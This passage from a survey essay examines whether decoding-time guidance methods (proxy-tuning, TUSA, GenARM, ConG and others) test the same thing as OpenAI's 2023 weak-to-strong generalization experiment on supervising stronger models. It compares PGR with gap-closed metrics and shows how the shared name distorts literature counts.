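To test this, they took over 700 prompts with good answers and kept the first 100 tokens of each answer. Large pretrained models wrote nine other openings for each prompt. The researchers then ranked all ten by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. The good opening usually ranked somewhere in the middle, so the large models were unlikely to produce it. But when the models continued from it, a reward model tended to rate the complete reply highly. The perplexity of the rest of a good answer also fell as the models read more of it, most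 steeply near the beginning.

The method has three steps:

1. The small model drafts a reply.
2. The large model computes the probability it would have given to each drafted token.
3. The program finds the first point where the geometric mean of the last six probabilities reaches 0.8. It discards the draft after that point, and the large model writes the rest.

Averaging over six tokens keeps one unusual word from determining whether the switch happens. For example, five probabilities of 0.9 and one of 0.5 have a geometric mean of about 0.82, which is high enough for the switch.

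The small model, Pilot-3B, is a 3B Llama model that the team trained further with DPO. The training data contained answers from several open models, one with 70 billion parameters, so Pilot-3B had learned partly from much stronger models.

Guidance from Pilot-3B raised the pretrained Llama 3 70B model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 2.5% to 20.1%. The best of the six other methods tested reached 7.8%. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school math benchmark, stayed at 82.2%. The 27B Gemma 2 model's scores rose from 3.3% to 23.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 82.6% to 85.5% on GSM8K.

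Some of the AlpacaEval gain may come from the small model's own writing. In a sample of 100 replies, 57 switched to the large model only after the detailed answer had begun. Stricter switching rules, which leave more of the reply to the small model, also raised the score. The main comparison doesn't include a score for Pilot-3B alone, so it doesn't show how much the large model added.

On math, the opening seems to pass on little of the small model's ability. Pilot-3B, the stronger model in this pairing, scores 77.3% on GSM8K by itself, but a 2B Gemma model improved only from 33.6% to 39.1% when Pilot-3B wrote its openings. The switch comes early on math problems, so Gemma still did most of the reasoning. Song and colleagues think the large model mainly picks up a helpful style from the draft.

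### Guidance at only some of the tokens

Two papers from 2026 restrict guidance to selected tokens. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues) intervenes where the large model is uncertain, while *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues) intervenes where the small model is confident.

In the first method, the guide is a value model, which reads an unfinished reply and predicts how a reward model would rate the complete one. The program takes the large model's ten most likely next tokens and multiplies the probability of each by e raised to the predicted value. It does this only when the large model's entropy is high:

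entropy = −Σ p × log p

The best entropy threshold was usually about 1.0. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 0.69 and three have 1.10, so guidance applies mainly where the large model has the equivalent of about three good options.

Most of the experiments used a value model as large as the model it guided. In these, guidance worked best when the program steered 20% to 80% of tokens, and steering more sometimes made the replies worse. In a separate test, a 4B value model guided Qwen3 models with 8B and 14B parameters, and a 3B one guided an 8B Llama model. Guidance still worked well, often with an even smaller share of tokens steered. Hu and colleagues conclude that small value models learn enough about good replies to steer much larger models.

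The reward model that graded these replies comes from the same Skywork series as the one that supplied the training scores, which could favor the method. As a check, GPT-4o also graded replies in some of the settings, and the results showed the same trends.

The second method, called TUSA, takes its guide from an earlier system, MARA. This guide has only 4 million parameters and accepts or rejects each token that the large model proposes. After a rejection, the program moves to the next candidate. MARA applies the guide to every token, but Zhu and colleagues found that its decisions were often close to a coin flip. They therefore calculate a score that shows whether the guide is worth following:

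score = (log 2 − entropy of the guide's decision) × rarity of the token

Log 2, about 0.69, is the entropy of a fair coin flip. If the guide gives rejection a probability of 55%, the first factor is only 0.005, and at 90% it is 0.37. Rarity runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when fewer documents contain the token, so it is low for "the" and high for "trafficking". The guide can reject a token only if the token's score is high compared with those of recent tokens.

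The team tested TUSA on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It skipped guidance at about half of the tokens but took roughly as long as MARA, because the large model accounts for most of the running time. On two tests of general instructions, TUSA's average net win rates over MARA were 4.9% and 5.6%.

The abstract also reports an improvement of up to 15.6% in "safety preference", which averages helpfulness and harmlessness on a set of safety questions. In the best case, TUSA's replies had a net win rate over MARA's of 36.2% for helpfulness but −5.5% for harmlessness. On another safety benchmark, BeaverTails, TUSA's replies were less harmless than MARA's for four of the five models. Intervening less often clearly made the replies more helpful, but the evidence that it made them safer is mixed.

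### From the name of a method to the name of a setting

In June 2024, Fan and colleagues called their approach "weak-to-strong specialization". They also applied the label to earlier work under the heading "Weak-to-Strong Generation", discussing the 2023 experiment first, then contrastive decoding, Aligner, emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning. Grouping these methods by the relative size of the models made them look as if they derived from the experiment, although contrastive decoding and emulated fine-tuning predate it.

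The wording shifted towards a setting in October 2024, when Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, tested their method in what they called "the weak-to-strong guidance setting". Their guide is a small reward model that scores every possible next token at once:

score = large + (1/β) × small reward model

A 7B reward model guided Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The guided 70B model recovered more than 70% of the gap between the 70B model's win rates before and after DPO training, measured against the 7B Tulu 2 model. Against GPT-4, it recovered about 60% of the gap with length correction and 50% without it.

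Xu and colleagues write that this result "exemplifies" the generalization that OpenAI found. In an appendix, they present "weak to strong supervision" as important for aligning superhuman models. They divide it into a training-time branch, which contains the 2023 experiment, and a test-time branch, which contains Aligner, emulated fine-tuning and weak-to-strong search. But in the main text they give a more practical reason for using a small guide, the cost of training a 70B model.

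*LLMdoctor* (2026) contains almost the same test under the heading "Weak-to-Strong Guidance", a phrase that by then named a standard test for guidance methods. A 7B model again guided Tulu 2 models at three sizes. At 70B, the guided model had a length-controlled win rate of 82.5% against the 7B model, compared with 82.0% for the version trained with DPO.

In November 2025, Ding and colleagues treated OpenAI's experiment as an early version of their own approach, W2S-AlignTree. In their method, a large model writes the text for each branch of a search tree, and two small models, one tuned and one untuned, score the branches. They describe earlier attempts such as OpenAI's as "largely preliminary" and object that these offer no real-time control during decoding. This is an odd standard for OpenAI's experiment, which Burns and colleagues designed to study supervision during training.

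Hu and colleagues don't use the label in their title or abstract. They use it in their experiments, where "the Weak-to-Strong (W2S) setting" means that the value model is smaller than the model it guides, and they cite the 2023 paper for the term. They cite it again when they classify Nudging, a method in which a small aligned model replaces some of a large model's tokens, as "weak-to-strong". Both times, they cite it as a source for the term rather than for a result that their work depends on.

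Zhu and colleagues, in a September 2026 paper, cite OpenAI's 2023 paper for a claim closer to the experiment's purpose, that guiding or supervising large models with small ones is an effective approach to scalable oversight. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, had treated scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization as complementary, but Zhu and colleagues merge them. For "the Weak-to-Strong Guidance principle", they instead cite four papers on decoding. One of these, on controlled decoding, first appeared in October 2023, before OpenAI's paper.

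They also write that, in all weak-to-strong generalization, the system's upper limit is "correlated with the weak supervisor's capability". The claim fits the 2023 findings if it means that better supervisors tend to give better results. But if it means that the supervisor's ability sets the limit, it contradicts the main finding, that students can outperform their supervisors.

Song and colleagues put "Weak-to-Strong Decoding" in their title in June 2025 but don't cite the 2023 paper. That paper had been out for eighteen months, so timing can't explain the omission. They do cite Aligner and another paper with "weak-to-strong alignment" in its title, so the phrase could have reached them through later work.

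### Contrastive decoding as a source of training data

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, first posted in October 2025 and published at ICML in 2026, combines the two lines of research. Its method, ConG, uses a weak model to produce training data for a strong one, as in OpenAI's experiment, but generates that data with a technique from the decoding papers.

In the original design, the strong model may learn the weak model's errors, so the researchers wanted better answers from the same weak model without using human feedback or a separate reward model to choose them. They noticed that the tuned-minus-untuned difference, which acts as a reward, has the same form as the score in contrastive decoding, so text that scores well under one should score well under the other.

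The weak model exists in two versions, before and after alignment. At each token, the program combines them:

score = aligned − (1 − α) × unaligned

Both terms are log-probabilities. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary decoding from the aligned model, while setting it to 0 counts only the difference between the versions. Suppose α is 0.5 and the aligned model gives two tokens log-probabilities of −1.0 and −1.2, while the unaligned model gives them −1.0 and −2.4. The scores are −0.5 and 0, so the second token scores higher because alignment made it much more likely. As in the original contrastive decoding, the program first removes tokens that the aligned model rates as far less likely than its top choice.

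Unlike in proxy-tuning, the large model has no part in this formula. The two weak models write complete answers, and the strong model then learns from them in two stages:

1. The researchers fine-tune the strong model on the contrastive answers.
2. The fine-tuned model answers the same prompts itself. The researchers train it with DPO to prefer the contrastive answers to its own.

The second stage is almost the reverse of OpenAI's confidence loss, which reinforces the strong model's own answers where they differ from the weak labels. ConG is based on the assumption that contrastive decoding has made the weak answers better than the strong model's own.

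In the main experiments, 3B models supervised Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. The table gives averages of four win rates from two instruction-following benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| Training of the strong model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Answers from the unaligned weak model | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Answers from the aligned weak model | 35.9 | 27.2 |
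| Weak answers with the confidence loss | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| WeakTeacher, the best earlier method tested | 43.5 | 32.6 |
| ConG, first stage only | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| ConG, both stages | 52.7 | 41.6 |

The quality of the weak answers evidently mattered a lot. Ordinary answers from the aligned weak model barely helped, while contrastive answers raised the Qwen model's average by almost 13 points after the first stage alone. The strong models also kept their other abilities. The Qwen model scored 80.4% on GSM8K before the two stages and 80.2% after them.

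The low scores for OpenAI's methods are compatible with the 2023 results. The strong models here had already learned to follow instructions, so training them on worse answers could damage them, whereas OpenAI started with models that had only been pretrained. OpenAI's confidence loss was also designed for yes-or-no questions, so it must have been adapted here for written answers.

ConG's students outperformed weaker models trained on similar data. The 3B Qwen model averaged 37.8 after ordinary DPO and 45.5 after both stages of ConG, compared with 52.7 for the 7B student. This is weak-to-strong generalization in the original sense, although the main results don't include a strong ceiling or PGR.

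The paper also merges the two histories. Its discussion of related work lists emulated fine-tuning and weak-to-strong search among the studies "subsequent" to OpenAI's, although emulated fine-tuning came first. The paper dates emulated fine-tuning to its conference publication in 2024, which may explain the mistake.

Contrastive decoding improved the weak model's answers, but ConG still helped a 7B model less when the supervisor had 1.5 billion parameters than when it also had 7 billion. This is the least encouraging result for oversight, because the benefit shrank as the gap between the models grew.

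## Whether guidance at decoding time tests what the experiment tested

Unlike ConG, most of the decoding methods leave the strong model untrained, yet several of the papers on them also call the results weak-to-strong generalization. Whether that term fits depends partly on how broadly one reads the 2023 paper and partly on what the results measure.

### The case for kinship

Burns and colleagues posed a broad problem that doesn't require fine-tuning, and they tried putting weak labels in prompts as well as fine-tuning on them. They listed convenience as one benefit of their setup, since success would make today's models easier to align. A method with a practical motive can therefore still belong to this line of research.

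Both lines of work also rely on abilities that the strong model already has. The students in the 2023 experiment drew on what they had learned in pretraining, and Song and colleagues write that a pretrained model has great potential to answer well once it has a good beginning. In both, the weak model indicates which behavior someone wants.

The most precise argument comes from WSPO, the preference-training method that Zhu and colleagues presented as an extension of the 2023 experiment. They train a strong model on the difference between a small model before and after alignment. The training aims at this distribution over responses, up to rescaling:

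trained strong model ∝ strong model × (small tuned / small untuned)^(1/γ)

With γ = 1, this has the same form as emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning. WSPO trains the strong model's weights towards the target, while the decoding methods approximate the target token by token without changing the weights. If both worked perfectly, they would produce the same responses with the same probabilities, so on this view changing the weights is just one way to implement the result.

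However, the argument connects guidance to WSPO more closely than to the 2023 experiment, where students learned from the supervisor's answers. A model's answers reflect both what tuning taught it and the preferences it had before. *Proxy OPD* (2026) bases a training method on this distinction, transferring only the change that tuning made in a proxy model, because copying the proxy's full output would also transfer its original preferences. OpenAI's students learned from the whole mixture, including the supervisor's mistakes, whereas guidance with a tuned and untuned pair subtracts much of it in advance.

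### The case against

Generalization normally means learning from some examples and then doing well on others. In the 2023 experiment, the student models were tested without their supervisors. With guidance, as with Aligner's corrections, the large model returns to its earlier behavior once the developer removes the small models. If any model generalizes from training data to new prompts, it is the small tuned one.

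The difference between guiding a model at decoding time and training it on weak labels matters for oversight. Burns and colleagues wanted to know whether a strong model could solve hard problems when its supervisor's labels are incomplete or flawed. Guidance helps on such problems only if the guide's signal still points in a useful direction. A guidance experiment can test that, but it can't test whether a strong model can learn from flawed labels and then solve the problems without them.

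Training on weak labels also carries a risk that guidance lacks. On OpenAI's reward modeling task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within one pass through the data, because it was learning the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on that task and 15 on the language datasets, but finding that point required correct labels. Guidance that is too strong can also spoil a model's answers, but a developer can reduce it without retraining the model.

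Burns and colleagues had doubts even about their own version of the experiment that used prompting instead of fine-tuning. They suspected that prompting works especially well on tasks that resemble the pretraining data, which would make its results a poorer guide to superhuman models than fine-tuning results. Guidance may have the same weakness, because it mostly chooses among responses that the large model is already fairly likely to give.

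"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports a side experiment in which AlexNet, an older image classifier, supervised models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The supervised models did much better than AlexNet. Guidance couldn't have produced this result, because before training such a model has no class predictions for a guide to adjust.

A weaker objection is that guidance is usually developed for practical reasons, not to study oversight. Song and colleagues cite the enormous cost of fine-tuning large models, and Hu and colleagues cite the lower latency and greater flexibility of small value models. A result can be informative about oversight whatever its original purpose. But purpose does affect design, because someone who wants cheap alignment has no reason to use a deliberately poor supervisor or to check whether its mistakes spread.

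Some researchers already distinguish the two lines of work. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026), which is about steering flow models, a type of generative model, uses "weak-to-strong generalization" only for training a strong model with weak supervision. It discusses decoding methods separately, though under the same heading.

### Two percentages for one result

The disagreement also affects how researchers measure success. Suppose four models get these scores on a test:

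| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Large, untuned | 30 |
| Small, tuned | 40 |
| Large, guided by the small model | 54 |
| Large, directly tuned | 60 |

The proxy-tuning team measured improvement from the untuned large model:

gap closed = (54 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 24/30 = 80%

PGR measures it from the small model, which takes the supervisor's place:

PGR = (54 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 14/20 = 70%

The guided model is 6 points short of the ceiling in both formulas, but the first divides this shortfall by 30 and the second by 20. As long as the guided model scores below the ceiling, the lower baseline gives the higher percentage. If the small model had scored 20 and the other scores had stayed the same, PGR would have been 34/40, or 85%.

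The choice of baseline can make a large difference in real data. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 2023 experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 of OpenAI's language datasets. On average, the strong student scored 75.1% before training and 82.5% after training on weak labels. The weak supervisor scored 79.2%, and the strong model trained on correct labels scored 86.3%. Weak supervision closed 66% of the gap between the student's starting score and its score with correct labels. PGR, which uses the supervisor's score as the starting point, is 46% when calculated from the same averages.

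Goel and colleagues also argue that this ceiling is too low, because the supervisor gets some questions right that the strong model gets wrong even after training on correct labels. Combining the knowledge of both models would raise the ceiling to 89.2%. The two percentages then fall to 52% and 33% for the same trained student.

WSPO is an extreme case. It raised the Qwen2 7B instruction model's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 39.7 to 49.6, using a small tuned guide that scored only 4.0. Direct preference training lowered the large model's score to 39.3, so the supposed ceiling was below the starting point. PGR is therefore 129%, while the measure that starts from the untrained large model is −2,475%.

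Percentages from different papers therefore can't be ranked, even when they're calculated with the same formula. The ceiling may be a model tuned on the same data as the small one in one paper and a company's chat model with a different training history in another. Accuracy and win rates aren't interchangeable either, and a win rate depends on the opponent. For instance, figures of 88% for proxy-tuning and about 50% for the 2023 experiment don't show that proxy-tuning works better. A fair comparison requires all four scores on a common test.

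### When beating the guide is trivial

The 2023 result was surprising because the student scored higher than its supervisor, which the training didn't directly reward. Training on weak labels pulls a student towards its supervisor's score, since a student that learned to reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly would get the same score.

Guidance does not pull the large model toward the weaker one in this way. A large model that ignored its guide completely would keep its own score, which may already be higher than the guide's. On AlpacaEval, for example, Llama 3 70B scored 34.4% before Zhou and colleagues guided it with a model that scored 13.2%. The evidence that guidance worked is the 3.5-point gain over 34.4%.

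PGR can be high even when guidance has no effect. Suppose the guide scores 10, the untuned large model 35 and the directly tuned one 45. Guidance that changes nothing has a PGR of 25/35, or 71%. If the gain is measured from the untuned large model's score instead, it is zero, as it should be. Guidance studies should therefore use that score as the baseline, and compare the result with unguided methods that use as much computation.

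Training studies can run into the same problem if the student starts out well ahead of its supervisor. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, a 7B model scored 35.2 before training and 23.4 after ordinary fine-tuning on answers from an unaligned 3B model, whose average score was 22.8. The student lost almost 12 points but still finished ahead of its supervisor, by less than the margin of error.

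OpenAI's students were less exposed to this problem because they had only had pretraining. On seven of the language datasets, most model sizes did poorly without examples in the prompt. But five correctly labeled examples made the largest models competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks, so some of their ability was easy to bring out. In the repeat by Goel and colleagues, the supervisor started four points ahead of the student on average, so the student did have to overtake it.

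### Whether the theory carries over

If the explanations of weak-to-strong generalization also applied to guidance, that would be better evidence that the two are related than their shared name is. One of the best-known explanations is in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024). Its main result concerns tasks where the answer is a number, and measures error as the average squared difference between two sets of answers.

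They assume that the strong model's pretrained representation of the data stays fixed, and that fine-tuning only chooses a function to apply to it, such as a final layer. This limits the answers that the model can learn to give. The correct answers are within its reach, but the supervisor's flawed ones may not be. Training picks the reachable answers closest to the supervisor's. The reachable answers must also form a convex set, which means that any average of two members is also a member. A version of the Pythagorean theorem then gives:

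student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Misfit is the remaining difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The student does better than the supervisor because it can't reproduce some of the supervisor's mistakes.

The proof works only if the student matches the supervisor as closely as it can. Any remaining disagreement then shows that the student is more accurate than the supervisor. A guided model was not trained to match its guide, so it may disagree because it is more accurate or because it has faults of its own. The size of the disagreement therefore doesn't guarantee that the guided model is better than its guide.

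*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the misfit result to a loss based on KL divergence. It also proves that, for classification, the student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement between the two models. A large improvement therefore requires disagreement, but training on weak labels reduces it. This conflict doesn't arise under guidance, because nothing reduces the disagreement.

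Guidance has a comparable guarantee, but for a different kind of improvement. Consider the exact version, which multiplies the large model's probability for each complete response by (small tuned / small untuned)^α and rescales the results. Let D stand for KL divergence and "ideal" for the distribution of responses that someone would want. Responses get the same tuned-minus-untuned score as in weak-to-strong search. It follows that:

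D(ideal‖large) − D(ideal‖guided) = D(guided‖large) + α × (average score of ideal responses − average score of guided responses)

The left side is how much closer guidance has brought the large model to the ideal. If ideal responses score at least as high as guided ones, this improvement is at least as large as the distance that guidance moved the model. The condition can fail when steering is so strong that guided responses score higher than good responses would. Methods that work token by token or search among samples only approximate exact guidance, so the guarantee is also approximate for them.

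The misfit theorem and the guidance formula match the two ways of measuring the gap. The theorem compares the student with its supervisor, while the formula compares the large model with its own starting point. Neither includes the other's baseline: the student's performance before training is absent from the theorem, and the guide's performance is absent from the formula.

Other explanations concern what training does inside the strong model. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a simplified two-layer network. Pretraining had identified a small region of the network's input space that contains the task-relevant feature, but not the feature's exact direction. They proved that repeated training steps on a weak model's output turn many of the network's neurons towards that direction. The number of steps needed depends on the dimension of the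 small region, not of the whole input space.

OpenAI's experiments similarly found that fine-tuning a strong model on flawed labels from a weaker one made the correct answers easier to read from the strong model's activations. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on correct labels. The probes averaged 72% accuracy on the original strong model, and new probes reached 78% after the model was fine-tuned on the weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%.

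Guidance can't reorganize a model in this way, because the large model processes any given text exactly as before. Guidance can change the activations only by changing the text that the model continues. It also can't erase anything the model has learned. By contrast, Awano and Suzuki had to prove that weak supervision preserves the network's other features, and they showed that ordinary fine-tuning can damage them.

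The role of pretraining carries over better to guidance. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a strong model with random initial weights can fail to learn a hard concept even from correct labels, but that it can outperform a weak supervisor if pretraining has brought it close enough to the concept. It also reports tests on hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of the Pythia and OLMo language models. Weak-to-strong generalization failed at early checkpoints and emerged fairly abruptly as pretraining continued. Guidance presumably also needs a large model that already knows something useful, though it might need that knowledge at a different stage.

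On balance, guidance addresses the broad problem that Burns and colleagues posed but doesn't test their main finding. It shows whether a weak signal can improve a strong model's output while the signal is present. The 2023 experiment tested whether a strong model can learn from flawed answers without reproducing the flaws. Theories of why this works depend mostly on that learning.

### An experiment that could test the connection

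Researchers could replace much of this argument with evidence by using the same weak signal twice, once to train a large model and once to guide it. The existing methods differ in two ways at once, in the signal they use and in whether they change the large model's weights:

| Weak signal | Large model trained | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The small model's answers | The 2023 experiment | Weakly labeled examples in the prompt |
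| The difference between small tuned and untuned models | WSPO | Emulated fine-tuning, proxy-tuning, weak-to-strong search |

The 2023 experiment and proxy-tuning differ in both row and column, so a fair test would compare the two columns within one row. Burns and colleagues did this for the first row on seven datasets. For the second row, Zhu and colleagues compared WSPO with other kinds of training but not with guidance, although they discuss three guidance methods as related work. Zhou and colleagues came close by using the same GPT-2 pair for both guidance and training, but their training runs had a different purpose.

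The new experiment would need a small model in tuned and untuned versions, a large untuned model, and, as a ceiling, the same large model tuned directly on the small model's tuning data. The tuned small model should outscore the untuned large model at the start, so that beating the small model isn't trivial. The tasks should have known answers, and some test questions should be harder than anything in the small model's training data.

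The signal's strength would have to match too. In their dialogue experiments, Zhu and colleagues used γ = 0.1, which raises the ratio of small-model probabilities to the tenth power, while proxy-tuning uses the first power. The training would also need careful tuning. WSPO added ten points on Arena-Hard in its developers' tests, but when the ConG team applied it to a newer Qwen model, the average score fell from 35.2 to 25.6.

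Similar final scores wouldn't show that the two uses work alike, because each could correct different mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted test questions by whether the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct labels had answered them correctly. On questions only the strong model got right, students trained on the supervisor's labels scored 71.9%, which suggests that training drew out knowledge they already had. On questions only the supervisor got right, they scored 42.2%, which suggests that some of its knowledge passed to them. Part of both figures must be luck, since each question has two possible answers. Sorting a guided model's answers in the same way would show whether it gains on the same questions.

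The most revealing variation would change the kind of mistakes the small model makes. Training on weak labels seems to work best when the mistakes are hard to copy, but under guidance the effect of an error depends on its size at a particular token, not on whether a student could learn its pattern. If the small pair shifts the log-probabilities by 2 units toward a wrong token, the right token will still be more likely if the large model scored it 3 units higher, but not if it scored it only 1 unit higher.

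Researchers could build two small models that make the same number of errors, with the same average size, where one model's errors follow a simple rule and the other's are random. They could then use each small model both to train a large model and to guide one at decoding time. If the errors that follow a rule harm the trained model much more than the guided one, guidance experiments miss the danger that most worried Burns and colleagues. If they harm both equally, and both improve together as the models grow, guidance could be used to predict the results of training with less compute, even though the large model learns nothing from it.

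## How the mixed usage distorts counts of the literature

Researchers often treat the number of papers that followed an experiment as evidence that it opened a field. Xu, Yao and colleagues write in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2026) that "a growing body of research" has built on OpenAI's 2023 paper. Yao and colleagues write in their 2026 paper on pretraining that the result "catalyzed a wave of empirical studies". The two papers share several authors, and both list examples instead of giving a total. A total would require deciding which papers to count, and the mixed use of "weak-to-strong" makes the two quickest methods unreliable.

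### Counting by name and counting by citation

Researchers can count the literature by searching titles for "weak-to-strong" or by collecting every paper that cites Burns and colleagues. Both methods can include irrelevant papers, which lowers precision (the share of papers found that are relevant), and miss relevant ones, which lowers recall (the share of relevant papers that are found).

A paper can pass both tests and still have little to do with the experiment. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has "Weak-to-Strong Data Filtering" in its title and cites OpenAI's paper, but its weak model, GPT-2, doesn't label any data. Instead, GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, was used to choose training data for Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion. The paper measured how much each instruction helped GPT-2 predict the response, and kept the examples where it helped least. Models trained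 on the best 5% of the data did better than models trained on all of it. The responses the Llama models learned from came from much stronger OpenAI models, including GPT-4.

*Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data* (Mekala, Nguyen and Shang, 2024), from the same month, used a 350-million-parameter model to choose data for a 13-billion-parameter one. Its title doesn't contain "weak-to-strong", so a title search would miss it but count the other paper, even though the two are very similar.

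Name and citation can combine in four ways:

| | Continues the experiment | Does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Name and citation | *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Li and colleagues, on data filtering |
| Name only | None identified | Zhao and colleagues, on jailbreaking |
| Citation only | Goel and colleagues, on model similarity | Hu and colleagues, on steering at uncertain tokens |
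| Neither | None identified | DExperts |

A title search finds the papers in the first two rows, and a citation search finds those in the first and third. Neither search separates the papers in the left column from those in the right.

Citation counts can also be distorted because authors cite different versions of the experiment. Yao and colleagues cite both the conference paper and OpenAI's announcement. A database that lists these as separate works will split the citations between them, and adding the two totals will double-count papers that cite both.

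### Older and unrelated meanings

A search for the exact phrase "weak-to-strong" avoids most of the literature on boosting, but a looser search for the separate words doesn't. The use of "weak" and "strong" in boosting goes back to 1990, when the computer scientist Robert Schapire proved that a weak learner, a method only slightly better than guessing, can be turned into a highly accurate strong learner by training it repeatedly on different selections of the data and combining the results.

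Some recent papers connect the two traditions. *Weak-to-Strong Diffusion with Reflection* (Bai, Sugiyama and Xie, 2025) names AdaBoost, a boosting algorithm, and OpenAI's experiment as two examples of one "weak-to-strong concept". Its own method is for diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. A strong model removes some noise, then a weak model run in reverse puts some back. Together, these steps push the image in the direction in which the strong model differs from the weak one. The hope is that an ideal model lies further in that direction.

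In one test, both models had trained on 5,000 pictures of horses, but the strong model had also trained on 2,500 pictures of cars and the weak one on only 500. Each model tended to generate horses on its own, while the combination produced cars and horses in nearly equal numbers. The arithmetic resembles contrastive decoding and involves no supervision, but both counting methods would still include the paper.

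Another meaning comes from image segmentation, where a model assigns every pixel to a category, such as road or sky. Labeling pixels by hand is slow, so researchers also train on unlabeled images with a technique called weak-to-strong consistency. *Harnessing Group-Oriented Consistency Constraints for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation in CdZnTe Semiconductors* (2025) describes the usual version. The program makes a mildly altered copy of an image, for example by cropping or flipping it, and a heavily altered copy, for example by blurring or recoloring it. Where the model is confident enough about a pixel in the mild copy, its prediction becomes the training label for the same pixel in the heavy copy.

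In this technique, "weak" and "strong" describe the alterations, and there is only one model. But when summarized briefly as weak predictions supervising strong training, it sounds a lot like OpenAI's experiment, so a person or program sorting papers by their abstracts could easily confuse the two.

A cutoff date wouldn't remove these papers. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Consistency in Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2022) appeared 16 months before OpenAI's paper, but the usage has continued since. *Utilizing Weak-to-Strong Consistency for Semi-Supervised Glomeruli Segmentation* (Zhang, Denholm and colleagues, 2024) applied the technique to the kidney's filtering units, and *Image-Feature Weak-to-Strong Consistency* (2024) extended it from altered images to altered features inside the network.

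Searching the full text instead of titles makes the problem worse because it adds the semiconductor paper and *NLSR* (2024), which has ExPO's original name as a section heading.

### What a title search misses

Goel and colleagues repeated OpenAI's experiment in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, but a search of titles for "weak-to-strong" misses the paper because its title describes their conclusion.

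The related-work section by Yao and colleagues shows roughly how common such omissions are. It lists 30 studies that followed the experiment, and 26 have "weak-to-strong" in their titles, with or without hyphens. The four exceptions are the paper by Goel and colleagues, one whose title abbreviates the phrase to "W2S", one that changes it to "weaks-to-strong" because it uses several supervisors, and one that refers only to "weak supervision". A title search would find 87% of this list. The true recall is probably lower, since authors who compile such a list are likely to search for the same words.

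The phrase can also appear within a work on another subject. In the doctoral thesis *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, Jukić (2025) reports weak-to-strong generalization in a method where a student model learns from a teacher's labels. The teacher produces the labels using examples in its prompt, and the student corrects some of the teacher's mistakes. Whether to count this work depends on whether "weak" has to mean a less capable model or can also mean unreliable labels.

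### Counts that change after the fact

Authors can change the result of a title search years later by renaming their papers. ExPO and Aligner both lost "weak-to-strong" from their titles, so a search of current titles no longer finds either. This correctly excludes ExPO, but it also excludes Aligner, which has at least a partial claim to belong.

Other authors kept the phrase and changed the words around it. Xu and colleagues first called their paper *On the Emergence of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) originally had "Understanding" at the start of its title. Yao and colleagues give both earlier titles in their reference list. Someone who merged that list with new search results and removed duplicates by title would count both papers twice.

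### A tally of 36 titles

Eighteen searches of the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2026 found 36 titles with the phrase, not including OpenAI's own. Each search combined "weak-to-strong" with one of these terms: generalization, jailbreaking, search or decoding guidance, consistency segmentation, data filtering, diffusion, theory (for 2026 only), alignment, reasoning, extrapolation, decoding, backdoor, vision, ensemble or debate, misfit, trustworthiness, correction, and co-supervised. ExPO and Aligner appear under their first titles. The 36 papers fall into these groups:

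- Training on weak labels, mainly theory (11): Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*; *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026); *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026); Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*; *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025); *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*; *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*; Awano and Suzuki; Charikar and colleagues; Xu and colleagues; Yao and colleagues.
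- Training on weak labels, mainly experiments and methods (11): *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026); *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025); *Generalizing Trust* (2025); *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024); *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024); Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*; *Vision Superalignment* (2024); *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024); *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024); *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*; *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*.
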